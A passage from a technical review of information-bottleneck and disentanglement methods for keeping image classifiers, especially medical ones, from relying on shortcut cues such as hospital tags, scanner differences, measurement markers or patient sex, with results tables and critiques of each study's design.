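The last term rewards the two codes for together containing enough information to reconstruct the image. The third penalises any information about the label in Zₙ. A cue that predicts the label therefore has to go into Z, since it is needed for reconstruction but penalised in Zₙ. In practice, a decoder reconstructs the image from both codes. A small classifier is trained to predict the label from Zₙ, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. A second adversary pushes the two codes towards independence.

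The table shows error rates, so lower is better. The corrupted images have added noise, blur, fog and similar disturbances.

| Test images | Ordinary training | VIB | NIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 6.1% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 16.0% | 15.2% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), corrupted | 41.3% | 42.2% | 35.8% |
| Handwritten digits, corrupted | 34.5% | 37.6% | 29.8% |
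| CINIC-10, same classes as CIFAR-10 but including other photographs | 23.7% | 23.6% | 22.2% |

Plain VIB did slightly better than ordinary training on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and worse on the other two corrupted sets. NIB did best in every row, but with a different network, ResNet-18, it had a higher error on clean CIFAR-10 images than ordinary training (7.1% against 5.7%).

NIB also had higher certified robustness than VIB, a measure that gradient obfuscation can't inflate because it doesn't depend on how well an attack works. Jeong and colleagues averaged each network's predictions over many noisy copies of an image, which makes it possible to prove that no change below a given size can alter the answer. At one such size, they certified correct answers for 56.8% of images with NIB and 39.6% with VIB.

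The team's ablations, which removed or altered one part of the method at a time, suggest that the improvement did not come from compression. With ResNet-18, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 23.3% to 26.3%, about the same as with ordinary training. Pictures reconstructed from the codes suggest that this happened because a larger β pushed information about the object itself into the nuisance code. Removing the reconstruction loss raised the error to 29.2%. Removing the pressure for the codes to be independent lowered the error to 22.4%, even though the supporting theory assumes that they are independent.

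That theory also requires that a change to the images preserve the total information about the label, and it guarantees that NIB's code then keeps all of that information. Swapping the round and square tags in the invented two-hospital example meets this requirement, so the guarantee holds even though a classifier that relies on the tags would fail after the swap. NIB therefore protects against cues that become unreadable, but not against shortcuts that stay readable and change meaning.

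Retraining the final layer at a new hospital can use the lung patch only if compression has kept it. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* that VIB applies the same pressure to every part of its code, so it suppresses weak but useful features along with the noise.

Their framework, AdverISF, also uses two encoders, one for the task and one for noise. A discriminator classifies whether each pair of task and noise codes came from the same example or was shuffled. When it can no longer distinguish the two cases, the codes are approximately independent. The noise code then goes into a second pair of encoders to extract useful features that the first pair missed, and the final prediction uses the features from every round.

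Most of Ning and colleagues' tests used tabular data, such as the composition of concrete, but one used CIFAR-10 with very few training images. The table gives accuracy, and the AdverISF column shows the version that trains its rounds one after another. InfoR-LSF is an earlier extension of VIB designed to retain more features.

| Training images | Ordinary training | VIB | InfoR-LSF | AdverISF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
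| 100 | 23.3% | 25.8% | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| 300 | 32.3% | 34.5% | 35.7% | 36.8% |
| 1,000 | 45.1% | 48.4% | 54.2% | 51.9% |

The experiment doesn't test Ning and colleagues' claim that their method avoids overfitting to background textures, because the test photographs have unaltered backgrounds and come from the same source as the training photographs. The accuracies do show that VIB helps when data are scarce, and that methods designed to keep more information can help further. In the ablations, which used tabular data, removing the later rounds hurt performance most. Removing the discriminator mainly made the results less stable when data were scarce.

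If the strongest feature in a medical dataset is a hospital tag, the first round of AdverISF would probably extract the tag, and a later round might recover the lung patch. The prediction would then use both the tag and the patch, which an ordinary network could also do.

### Text as a fixed target

In *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) give a reason for going beyond plain VIB that relates more directly to shortcuts. Penalizing I(X;Z) alone does not separate the object from domain-specific cues, because those cues may also predict the label in the training domains.

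Lyou and colleagues use Fischer's conditional penalty, I(X;Z|Y), and give each class a fixed target. The target is the code that CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, computes for a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". One part of the loss pulls each image's code towards the target for its class and away from the other targets. A second makes the codes within a class point in the same direction, and a third aligns their average with the target. They chose text because they found that codes from image networks contained much information about the domain, while those from language networks contained almost none.

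On PACS, a ResNet-50 network trained this way reached 96.9%, compared with 89.4% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Across five benchmarks, the average was 75.4%, against 68.3%. On NICO++, which groups photographs by surroundings such as grass, rock and water, the same network scored 95.7% on unseen surroundings, while its closest competitor scored 82.6%. These gains are much larger than MetaVIB's, but the main comparisons don't include a plain VIB, so they can't show how much the change of penalty contributed.

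The ablations are more informative about what helped. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on two of the benchmarks.

| Parts of the loss | OfficeHome, 65 classes | DomainNet, 345 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pull towards the class target only | 73.4% | 35.5% |
| With alignment of the class average | 76.0% | 37.3% |
| With concentration within each class | 78.9% | 57.6% |
| All three | 79.0% | 58.3% |

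Drawing the codes of each class together accounts for most of the improvement. Replacing the text targets with random ones lowered accuracy on OfficeHome only from 79.0% to 76.6%, still above the 74.4% of the best earlier method. On DomainNet, the same change lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 36.4%, so the meaning of the text seems to matter when there are many similar classes.

A random target contains no information about what a dog or a chair looks like, and a text target has no direct connection to particular pixels. In both cases, the network learns from the training images how to map a picture to the target. In a medical version, the phrase "an X-ray showing pneumonia" would give every pneumonia image the same target, and the network could learn to map images to it using the tag. The conditional penalty would not prevent this if the tag matched the diagnosis in every training image, because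 a code that copied the tag would have an I(X;Z|Y) of zero.

### What a better average can hide

Accuracy on an unseen domain averages over images where a shortcut helps and images where it misleads. If 95% of the images in a new domain have a background that suits the object and 5% have a misleading one, a network that classifies 80% of the first group and 40% of the second correctly has an average accuracy of 78%. A new training method that raised the first figure to 82% and lowered the second to 20% would raise the average to 78.9%. That is a larger gain than plain VIB achieved on PACS or VLCS, even though the network would do much worse when the background misleads.

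Another method might instead bring the two groups to 78% and 70%, removing most of the difference between them but lowering the average to 77.6%. A developer who chose by average accuracy would reject this method and keep the first.

An average gain can also have nothing to do with the background. The network may have become better at recognising outlines, which helps with sketches, or its training data may have included similar pictures. Lyou and colleagues acknowledge that large pretraining collections may have contained images like those in the supposedly unseen domains. To reduce this problem, they repeated their test with DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, and their method kept a clear lead. They still concede that such leakage currently makes it hard to tell how much of the reported progress is real.

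Jeong and colleagues came closer to testing a shortcut when they evaluated NIB on the Backgrounds Challenge, which pastes objects onto new backgrounds taken from pictures of either the same class or a randomly chosen class. In the smaller of their two ImageNet networks, NIB raised accuracy on both kinds of picture compared with ordinary training, from 77.8% to 80.5% with random-class backgrounds and from 86.3% to 88.3% with same-class backgrounds. The gap between the two, which reflects how much the background matters, therefore narrowed only from 8.5 to 7.8 points. In the larger network, it narrowed from 7.3 to 7.1 points.

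## Bottleneck experiments on medical images

A brief literature search found no study that trained a plain VIB to classify medical images, tested it on images from a hospital not used in training, and measured whether it still relied on a shortcut. A few studies tested a related method on images from other hospitals but did not check for a shortcut. The closest test of whether a bottleneck removes a shortcut used images from a single hospital and changed the suspected shortcut directly, and its result favours the bottleneck.

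### Measurement marks on thyroid ultrasound

Doctors often measure a thyroid nodule by placing small markers around its edge on the ultrasound image, and the machine saves the markers as part of the picture. In *Texture Synthesis Based Thyroid Nodule Detection From Medical Ultrasound Images*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a network trains on these marked images and then has to find nodules in new scans without markers.

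The study used 2,459 images from one Chinese hospital. The 1,791 training images had markers. The other 668 had none and were used for testing, along with copies to which doctors had added markers. One network learned to draw a box around each nodule. Its mean average precision, a score that combines how many nodules it finds with how many of its boxes are correct, was 99.5% on the marked copies and 27.5% on the unmarked originals. Only the markers differed between the two tests, so the network depended on them.

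The team tested the VIB on a simpler task, in which a network had to decide whether a small piece of an image contained a nodule. They trained a ResNet-50 with and without a VIB and changed the markers in the test pieces. The table gives the accuracy.

| Markers in the test pieces | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with VIB |
|---|---|---|
| On all pieces | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| Only on pieces with a nodule | 76.7% | 93.0% |
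| None | 64.5% | 95.9% |

The network with the VIB scored 3 points lower than the network without it when every piece had markers, and 31 points higher when none did. This is direct evidence that the VIB network depended much less on the markers, and it is the most encouraging result for compression on medical images.

However, the ordinary network's errors don't fit the shortcut "marker means nodule". A network that had learned this shortcut should do best when only the pieces with nodules have markers, but this one did much worse in that test than when every piece had them. The pieces with nodules were identical in both tests, so the extra errors must come from the 865 pieces without nodules. The accuracies imply that the network mistook at least 44% of these for nodules when they had no markers.

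The training data may explain this. Yao and colleagues state in one passage that they added artificial markers to the training pieces without nodules, but their main description of the data doesn't mention this. If they did, the network could have learned to tell artificial markers from real ones and to treat an artificial marker as a sign that there was no nodule. It is therefore unclear which shortcut the VIB suppressed.

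The comparison also lacks repeated runs, a stated value of β, and a test of whether another form of regularisation, such as dropout, might have had the same effect. The task probably suited compression. A nodule is usually visible in the image, while pneumonia on a chest X-ray is often less clear. The real feature in the nodule task therefore almost determines the label, which is the condition under which Ahuja and colleagues proved that compression can remove a shortcut. The VIB's 95.9% on unmarked pieces supports this reading.

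For the detection task, Yao and colleagues removed the markers from the training images instead. A generative network filled in the erased areas with plausible tissue, which raised the score on unmarked images from 27.5% to 89.6%. Developers can do this only for cues they know about and can locate. The VIB did not require this knowledge, but the team did not test it on detection, so the two methods can't be compared directly.

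### A bottleneck that collects the shortcut

In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) argue the opposite, that a network with a small latent code will keep the shortcut first, because a shortcut often takes little information to store and predicts the label well. Their method uses this tendency to separate the shortcut from everything else.

They first tested the idea on celebrity portraits. The task was to recognise blonde hair, and the team added a small blue patch to 90% of the portraits of blonde people. They trained networks with a hidden layer of 4, 32 or 128 numbers and made heat maps of the areas that influenced the prediction. The smaller the layer, the more the heat map concentrated on the patch. The team also trained a decoder to redraw portraits from a classifier's hidden layer. The decoder reproduced the patch sharply, but the faces it drew in pictures with a patch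 all looked much alike.

A narrow layer limits how many numbers the code contains, whereas a VIB penalizes the information the code carries about the image. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about VIBs, but it shows that a shortcut remained in a code that had lost most of the image.

Chroma-VAE builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has the same kind of noisy encoder and KL penalty as a VIB but learns to reconstruct the image.

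1. An encoder turns each image into a code with two parts, Z₁ and Z₂.
2. A decoder reconstructs the image from both parts, while a classifier predicts the label from Z₁ alone. Training lowers the sum of the reconstruction error, the KL penalty and the classification loss, with a weight on the last of these.
3. The developers discard this classifier and freeze the encoder.
4. They train a new classifier to predict the label from Z₂ alone and use it for the final predictions.

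The classification loss reaches the encoder only through Z₁, so Z₁ encodes the features that predict the label most easily. The decoder can get the blue patch from Z₁, so storing it again in Z₂ would increase the KL penalty without improving the reconstruction. Z₂ therefore encodes the rest of the image.

The table shows how well classifiers recognised blonde hair when the team moved the patch.

| Classifier | Patch on every blonde person | No patches | Patch on everyone else |
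|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| First classifier, reading Z₁ | 99.6% | 92.3% | 6.0% |
| Final classifier, reading Z₂ | 95.6% | 91.8% | 87.2% |

The first classifier relied on the patch as heavily as an ordinary network did, while the final one relied on it very little. The split matters more than the VAE. On coloured digits, a VAE whose classifier had access to the entire code scored 13.2% when the link between colour and label was reversed, compared with 17.8% for ordinary training, so learning to describe the whole image did not stop the classifier from relying on colour.

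Yang and colleagues also varied β, which here is the weight on the VAE's KL penalty. The table shows the final classifier's accuracy on coloured digits. A classifier that used only the digit's shape could reach at most 75%.

| β | Colour linked to the label as in training | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 62.8% |
| 100 | 50.6% | 49.4% |

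With stronger compression, accuracy fell almost equally on both test sets until the final classifier was guessing, because it could no longer identify the digit from Z₂. Separating the two parts of the code had already stopped the classifier from relying on colour, so extra compression could only lower accuracy.

### The chest X-ray results

Yang and colleagues assembled about 20,000 chest X-rays, roughly half from the NIH collection and half from CheXpert. They selected images so that 90% of those from CheXpert showed pneumonia and 90% of those from NIH did not. A network could therefore use the look of each collection as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The team measured accuracy in each of the four combinations of collection and diagnosis and reported the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy.

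They compared Chroma-VAE with ordinary training and with Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| JTT | 64.2% | 52.3% |
| Chroma-VAE | 59.9% | 57.8% |

The ordinary network failed almost completely on one group, as we would expect if it was recognising which collection an image came from. Chroma-VAE scored about the same in every group, so it seems to have depended very little on the collection, but it also recognised little pneumonia. Random guessing would score 50% in every group, which would raise the worst group's score by about 40 points, compared with 47.5 for Chroma-VAE.

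Yang and colleagues attribute the low average to the VAE, which models X-rays imperfectly and so leaves some signs of disease out of the code. This is plausible, since a faint patch in the lungs contributes little to the reconstruction error. The experiment tests whether the classifier can ignore a known difference between two collections. It had no third hospital, so it doesn't test whether the classifier works at other hospitals.

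### When the disease ends up in the discarded part

Another possible reason for the low accuracy is that signs of pneumonia went into Z₁. Something similar happened with the portraits. When the patch was on every portrait except those of blonde people, the final classifier scored 87.2%, compared with 92.1% for a reference classifier that did not rely on the patch. Yang and colleagues conclude that Z₁ contained some useful information as well as the shortcut.

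The same could easily happen with a partly reliable hospital tag. In the invented two-hospital example, a classifier that already uses the tag can lower its loss by 0.11 bits if it also uses the lung patch, so training encourages Z₁ to store both. Once it does, the decoder no longer needs the lung patch in Z₂, and the final classifier may never receive it. A small Z₁ reduces this risk, but in the X-ray experiment Z₁ had 64 numbers, half of the code, which is ample room for a tag and a lung patch.

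The method can fail more seriously if the disease is the easier cue. Z₁ would then encode the disease, and the final classifier would have to predict the diagnosis from the remaining information, including any shortcut. Badgeley and colleagues found no sign of a shortcut in the Adelaide hip fracture model. On similar data, Chroma-VAE might well discard information about the fracture and make the classifier depend on the scanner.

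Developers therefore need to know what Z₁ contains before they discard it. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping one part of the code, replacing the other with random noise, and looking at the pictures the decoder produces. If every picture made from Z₁ has the blue patch but a different face, the separation has worked. It is much harder to see whether such a picture preserves the faint texture of one manufacturer's scanner.

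Shortcuts that cover the whole image are also a problem, because they may take a lot of information to describe. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this for backgrounds such as land or water behind a bird. Zech and colleagues found traces of the hospital system in most regions of a chest X-ray, and some of these traces could remain in Z₂. The final classifier would be likely to use them, because it trains on the same data, in which the collection still predicts the diagnosis. Chroma-VAE's similar average and worst-group scores suggest that it used few such traces, but training a probe to predict the collection from Z₂ would test this more directly.

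Chroma-VAE has one advantage over a plain bottleneck, which cannot separate a shortcut from the disease if the two coincide in every training image. Chroma-VAE also trains its encoder to reconstruct the image, which encourages it to keep both cues. On pictures that joined a digit to an item of clothing, where the two matched perfectly in training, Chroma-VAE reached 73.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 0.6% for ordinary training. In the COVID-19 datasets that took infected and uninfected patients from separate sources, the source likewise coincides with the diagnosis, but X-rays are much harder to reconstruct than small pictures of coats and dresses.

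### Selecting regions

Several medical methods use a bottleneck to select which parts of an image a network uses. Li and colleagues' method for microscope slides uses one to select which of a slide's thousands of patches to keep. They first train the bottleneck with the image network frozen, then retrain the image network on the highest-scoring patches. Finally, they use the retrained network to compute features for all the patches and train an ordinary slide classifier on those features.

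The final classifier therefore has no bottleneck and uses every patch, including any that the bottleneck had rejected. Compression affects the prediction only indirectly, by determining which patches the image network learned from.

The team trained their models to find breast cancer in the Camelyon-16 slides, then tested them on 150 Camelyon-17 slides, 30 from each of five medical centres. The table gives the AUROC for four slide classifiers, each tested with both a frozen image network trained on everyday photographs and the retrained network.

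| Slide classifier | Camelyon-16, frozen | Camelyon-16, retrained | Camelyon-17, frozen | Camelyon-17, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 82.4% | 96.9% | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| CLAM-SB | 87.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 72.5% |
| TransMIL | 88.3% | 96.7% | 70.6% | 71.7% |
| DTFD-MIL | 93.2% | 96.2% | 67.6% | 71.7% |

Retraining improved every score, but for three of the four classifiers it helped much more on Camelyon-16 than on Camelyon-17, which widened the gap between the datasets. The retrained networks may have learned cues specific to Camelyon-16, but differences in slides and patients could also have limited the improvement on Camelyon-17. Li and colleagues did not report a separate test of a shortcut alongside these scores.

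The F1 score, which depends on a fixed threshold for positive predictions, improved more than the AUROC. With CLAM-SB on Camelyon-17, F1 rose from 62.4% to 67.6%. Li and colleagues consider the F1 gain more relevant because hospitals usually keep the threshold fixed after they install a model.

These comparisons also do not isolate the effect of the bottleneck. The frozen network was trained on everyday photographs and never adapted to tissue, while the retraining also used artificially varied versions of the training images. Retraining another network on the same number of randomly chosen patches would show how much the selection contributed.

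Li and colleagues' attention maps show that the retrained model concentrated more on tumours. This helps a pathologist check the model, but a model can focus on a tumour and still rely on the wrong cue, because a tumour patch contains the laboratory's stain as well as the cancer cells. Limiting the number of bits could in principle discard the stain and keep the cell shapes, but it would tend to preserve the stain instead if the stain predicted the diagnosis better.

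### A bottleneck inside causal attention

Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bottleneck-based Causal Attention for Multi-label Medical Image Recognition*, aim to remove irrelevant detail and spurious cues. Their network produces an attention map for each disease, which weights some parts of the image more than others. A VIB with β = 0.001 adds noise to the maps and penalises the information in them. To deal with confounders, the team averages several attention maps from the network and pulls each towards the map from the VIB.

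Cui and colleagues describe this averaging as a causal intervention. Adjusting for a confounder normally means comparing cases with the same value of it, such as patients from the same hospital, and then averaging over its values. Their method instead gives equal weight to each of the network's own attention maps. If all of these maps highlight the same misleading cue, the average will too.

The team tested the method on 3,865 colonoscopy images with four types of lesion and on 2,208 retinal photographs with 20 labels. The table gives the mean average precision, which summarises how well the model ranks the images for each label.

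| Version | Colonoscopy | Retina |
|---|---|---|
| Without the VIB or the attention alignment | 75.3% | 72.8% |
| Simple VIB | 76.1% | 73.3% |
| VIB with a separate distribution for each label | 76.4% | 72.6% |
| Full method | 76.4% | 73.4% |

The differences were under 1.1 points, and the test sets contained only about 390 and 220 images. The simple VIB raised the share of cases found, averaged across retinal diseases, from 59.3% to 66.1%, but the F1 score across all labels, an overall measure of accuracy, fell from 68.8% to 67.4%.

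The version without a VIB also computes its attention maps differently, so the comparison combines the effects of the new maps, the noise and the penalty. Running the same noisy attention with β at zero would isolate the effect of the penalty. The final prediction averages two outputs, and only one of them comes from the features that the VIB restricts, so a cue could reach the prediction through the other.

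Cui and colleagues split each dataset at random. The retinal photographs came from three earlier collections, so each collection could supply both training and test images. Testing on a collection left out of training would have shown whether the method works on images from a new source, and comparing disease rates across the collections would have shown whether the source could act as a shortcut.

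*Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) gives a skin image two codes, one for causal features and one for spurious ones, and uses the term "information bottleneck" for a penalty on the information they share. This penalty keeps the codes from overlapping but doesn't limit what information about the image either contains. It would be zero if the causal code held the surgical ink and the other code held nothing related to it.

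### Small datasets and scanner noise

Apart from the ultrasound experiment, the clearest medical evidence in favour of compression comes from small training sets. In *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify microscope images of blood cells. They compared ordinary training with a plain VIB, a conditional penalty similar to Fischer's, and both penalties together. With four training images per class, accuracy averaged over the classes was 45.3% with ordinary training, 47.1% with a plain VIB and 48.7% with both penalties. The results varied by about 2 to 3 points between runs, so the plain VIB's advantage is uncertain.

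Using both penalties raised accuracy from 63.5% to 72.2% with 1% of the training data, but only from 92.9% to 94.5% with all of it. One would expect this difference if compression mainly prevents a network from memorising individual images. Zhang and colleagues also tested Center Loss, which draws the codes of each class together without limiting information. In that comparison, with 1% of the data, Center Loss reached 68.9% and both penalties together reached 71.3%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from drawing each class's codes together, as it did in Lyou and colleagues' experiments with text targets.

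For scanner noise, there is also a theoretical argument. Suppose N is some nuisance in the image, such as random grain, that has no connection with the diagnosis. If the code Z keeps everything the image reveals about the diagnosis, then a result by Achille and Soatto, which Zhang and colleagues use as motivation, guarantees that

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y)

The right-hand side is the information the code keeps beyond what the diagnosis requires. Lowering I(X;Z) therefore limits how much grain the code can contain. Grain can take thousands of bits to describe, so training with a bottleneck strongly favours dropping it. This gives a network with few training images less opportunity to memorise the grain.

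The guarantee does not cover a shortcut, because a shortcut is correlated with the diagnosis. Suppose a hospital tag matches the diagnosis in every training image, and half the images show disease. A code that copies the tag contains 1 bit of information about the image and 1 bit about the diagnosis, so the right-hand side is zero even though the code contains the whole tag.

A conditional penalty is zero for such a tag. Zhang and colleagues recognise that it can miss this kind of information, so they also keep the ordinary VIB penalty, but that penalty is just as large for a 1-bit code of the disease as for the tag.

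The random grain a scanner adds to an image takes many bits to store, but the part of the scanner's identity that predicts the diagnosis may take only 1 bit, as in the invented example of twenty scanners. A bottleneck can therefore discard nearly all the grain and keep the shortcut.

Results from unseen hospitals do not yet show how often this happens. *Domain Generalization for Medical Imaging Classification with Linear-Dependency Regularization* (2020) combines a variational encoder with a second constraint intended to capture what images from different sources have in common. It reports better performance than earlier methods on unseen sources in two medical tasks. This improvement cannot be attributed to compression alone, because the second constraint may have contributed to it.

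The missing test could reuse the design of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia experiment, in which they varied the disease rates at two hospital systems. Researchers could train the same networks with a VIB at several values of β and test them at a third hospital. If compression removes the hospital shortcut, the gap between internal and external AUROC should stop growing as the two disease rates diverge, and the network should still detect pneumonia among patients from the same hospital.

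## Experiments on medical images with methods that target the shortcut

Developers who know which cue is the shortcut, and have recorded it for every training image, can target it directly instead of relying on general compression. They can change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the diagnosis, or penalise the network for retaining it. Researchers have tested these methods on medical images more directly than VIBs.

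### Sex as a shortcut to fluid around the lungs

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens compared several of these methods on chest X-rays from CheXpert. The networks had to detect fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In the training data, 95% of the images showed a man with an effusion or a woman without one. Müller and Berens trained each method five times on different parts of the data and tested it on CheXpert's own test images, a balanced set, and an inverted set in which 95% of the images showed a woman with an effusion or a man without one.

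Most of the networks produced a code of four numbers. Two of these formed the task code, which a final layer used to predict the effusion. The other two formed a second code for predicting sex. A separate code for sex does not by itself stop a network from also storing information about sex in the task code.

Rebalancing shows the network images with the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis more often, until sex no longer predicts the diagnosis. These make up 5% of the images, so each one has to appear about 19 times as often as each of the rest. Sex carries 0.71 bits of information about the diagnosis before rebalancing and none after full rebalancing, so the network can no longer lower its training loss by using sex alone.

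Adversarial training works the same way as DANN. A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the classifier that predicts sex. It passes the code forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the encoder learns to make that classifier fail.

The other three methods add a penalty, λD(z₁, z₂), where D measures the dependence between the task code z₁ and the sex code z₂. Each method uses a different D.

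Distance correlation compares pairs of patients. If patients whose task codes are far apart also tend to have sex codes that are far apart, the penalty is high. In theory, the penalty is zero only if the two codes are independent.

Mutual information neural estimation (MINE) trains another network, T, to give high scores to two codes from the same image and low scores to two codes from different images. This gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

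I(z₁;z₂) ≥ average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

T learns to raise this estimate, and the encoder learns to lower it. The estimate is a lower bound, so a poorly trained T can make dependent codes look independent.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures whether two sets of points have the same distribution. Müller and Berens applied it to the task codes and the sex codes, which is a questionable test of independence. If both codes stored the patient's sex in the same way, they would have the same distribution and an MMD of zero, even though either could be predicted exactly from the other.

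The table gives the AUROC for effusion and, in the last column, how often a probe correctly predicted the patient's sex from the task code. Adversarial training has only one code, so the probe used that. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Balanced test | Inverted test | Sex read from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79% | 46% | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 88% | 84% | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 83% | 64% | 69% |
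| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 85% | 72% | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 79% | 49% | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 88% | 85% | 54% |
| MMD | 74% | 49% | 82% |
| MMD and rebalancing | 82% | 77% | 60% |
| MINE | 88% | 85% | 52% |
| MINE and rebalancing | 86% | 84% | 50% |

The ERM network had learned something about effusions, since it scored 79% on the balanced set and 46% on the inverted set, where a network that used only sex would score about 5%. Its inverted score was low because about nine in ten of the pairs that AUROC compares in that set are a sick woman and a healthy man, and in those pairs the patient's sex largely cancelled out the evidence from the lungs. The network also scored 79% on CheXpert's own test images, so the standard test revealed little of the problem.

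Rebalancing alone did about as well on the inverted set as the best of the more elaborate methods. The difference between 84% and 85% is much smaller than the variation of 3 to 5 points between runs. However, the probe could still read sex from the rebalanced network's task code 67% of the time. Rebalancing had mostly stopped the prediction from using sex but had not fully removed it from the code. If another hospital retrained the final layer on data in which sex and effusion were linked, the shortcut could return.

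Distance correlation barely helped until the team combined it with rebalancing, probably because the two codes could not be both accurate and independent on the original training data. If one code perfectly recorded effusion and the other sex, they would share 0.71 bits, because effusion and sex are linked. Rebalancing removes this conflict. Adversarial training faces the same conflict and also improved with rebalancing. MINE should face it too, yet it reached 85% on its own, and the experiment does not show why. MINE took 52 minutes to train, versus 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

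The ERM network's task code had only two numbers but still held the patient's sex. Two numbers without noise can store many bits, so this result doesn't show what a strict limit on information would do. Müller and Berens did not test a VIB, so their results don't show how one would compare. Rebalancing would, however, change which information a VIB's training objective favours keeping. In the original data, storing sex helps the network predict the diagnosis. After rebalancing, it no longer helps a network that already uses the lungs, but it still adds to the compression penalty, so the objective would favour dropping it.

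### An artificial filter and weaker shortcuts

Müller and Berens repeated the comparison on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. The networks had to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina. To create a shortcut that imitated a difference in equipment, the team applied a filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail. In training, the filter matched the diagnosis 95% of the time.

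Every method scored 98% or 99% on the original test images, none of which had the filter. On the inverted set, ERM scored 74%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. Rebalancing scored 90%, adversarial training 93%, MINE 97%, and distance correlation with rebalancing 98%. Adding the penalty to rebalancing seems to have helped here, although rebalancing alone also varied widely between runs, by 9 points.

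The OCT results also support the objection to MMD. With rebalancing alone, a probe detected the filter from the task code 80% of the time and drusen from the other code 54% of the time. Adding MMD raised these figures to 96% and 80%, so each code held more of the information meant for the other. Müller and Berens suggest that MMD may be sensitive to how the features are distributed, but a penalty that favors similarity between the two codes would also be expected to produce these results.

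The benefit of all these methods depended on how strongly the shortcut predicted the label. On the OCT scans, clear gains over ERM appeared only when the shortcut matched the label about 90% to 93% of the time, and they grew to 40 or 50 points at 98%. For effusion and sex, several methods helped at 70% to 85%. A developer therefore can't use one threshold to decide whether a correlation is weak enough to ignore.

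### A decoder that knows the scanner

A method can both target a named shortcut and compress the image. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) showed in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* that compression can remove a known variable if a decoder receives that variable separately.

Let C be the site where a hospital took the image X, and let Z be the code. The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to count what Z reveals about the image and the site together:

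I(Z;X) + I(Z;C|X) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X|C)

The encoder sees only the image, so once X is known, the site says nothing more about Z. The second term on the left is therefore zero, which leaves

I(Z;C) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|C)

The information a code holds about the site is everything it holds about the image, minus what it adds for someone who already knows the site. To remove the site, training should lower I(Z;X) while keeping I(Z;X|C) high. The first part is ordinary compression. For the second, a decoder reconstructs the image from both Z and C. Its reconstruction loss, −log p(x|z,c), is on average at least H(X|Z,C), the uncertainty about the image that remains when both are known. This gives an upper bound:

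I(Z;C) ≤ I(Z;X) + average reconstruction loss − H(X|C)

Suppose a code holds 10 bits about anatomy and 1 separate bit about the scanner. Dropping the scanner bit lowers I(Z;X) from 11 bits to 10 and does not make the reconstruction worse, because the decoder already receives the scanner as an input. Dropping a bit about anatomy would lower I(Z;X) by the same amount but would make the reconstruction worse. A plain VIB does not give the decoder the scanner as a separate input, so the code has to keep the scanner bit if it helps predict the diagnosis.

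For a classifier, Moyer and colleagues add this penalty to the information bottleneck. Training then maximises

I(Z;Y) − (β + λ) I(X;Z) + λ × average log p(x|z,c)

The developers need to know which site each training image came from, but not the site of the images they later classify, because the encoder and classifier never take C as input.

An adversary, by contrast, gives only a lower bound on I(Z;C), so an encoder can pass the test only because the adversary is weak. Moyer and colleagues compared the two approaches on US census records, predicting a person's finances from a code that should not reveal gender. A separate classifier recovered gender from their method's codes 77.6% of the time, compared with 88.8% for codes from an adversarial method. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 67.5% of the time. Their method also predicted finances slightly more accurately, at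 84.2% against 83.1%.

The upper bound is exact only if the decoder models the image correctly, and H(X|C) is unknown, so developers can lower the bound without knowing how many bits of information about the site remain.

### Brain scans from different machines

Moyer, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2019), in *Scanner Invariant Representations for Diffusion MRI Harmonization*, applied the idea to diffusion MRI, which maps nerve fibres in the brain by measuring how water moves through them. They used four kinds of scan of 15 people, from two machines with two protocols each. A network turned small blocks of each scan into a code of 32 numbers, and a decoder reconstructed the blocks from the code and a label for the machine and protocol. Changing the label converted a scan from one kind into another.

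Because the same people had been scanned on both machines, the team could compare each converted scan with a real one. The errors were smaller than those of an earlier method on all six conversions they tried.

They also trained classifiers to identify the kind of scan from the code. With all four kinds, these classifiers were right 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the team removed the compression terms but still gave the decoder the label, accuracy rose to 62%. For the two kinds that were hardest to convert between, removing compression raised accuracy from 63% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports the theory, since compression removed much of the information about the scanner, though some remained.

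Removing only the explicit penalty on I(Z;C) made little difference because the variational autoencoder's ordinary KL penalty compressed the code enough, as expected from the derivation. The network worked on very small blocks, so it could not correct scanner effects across larger areas of the brain.

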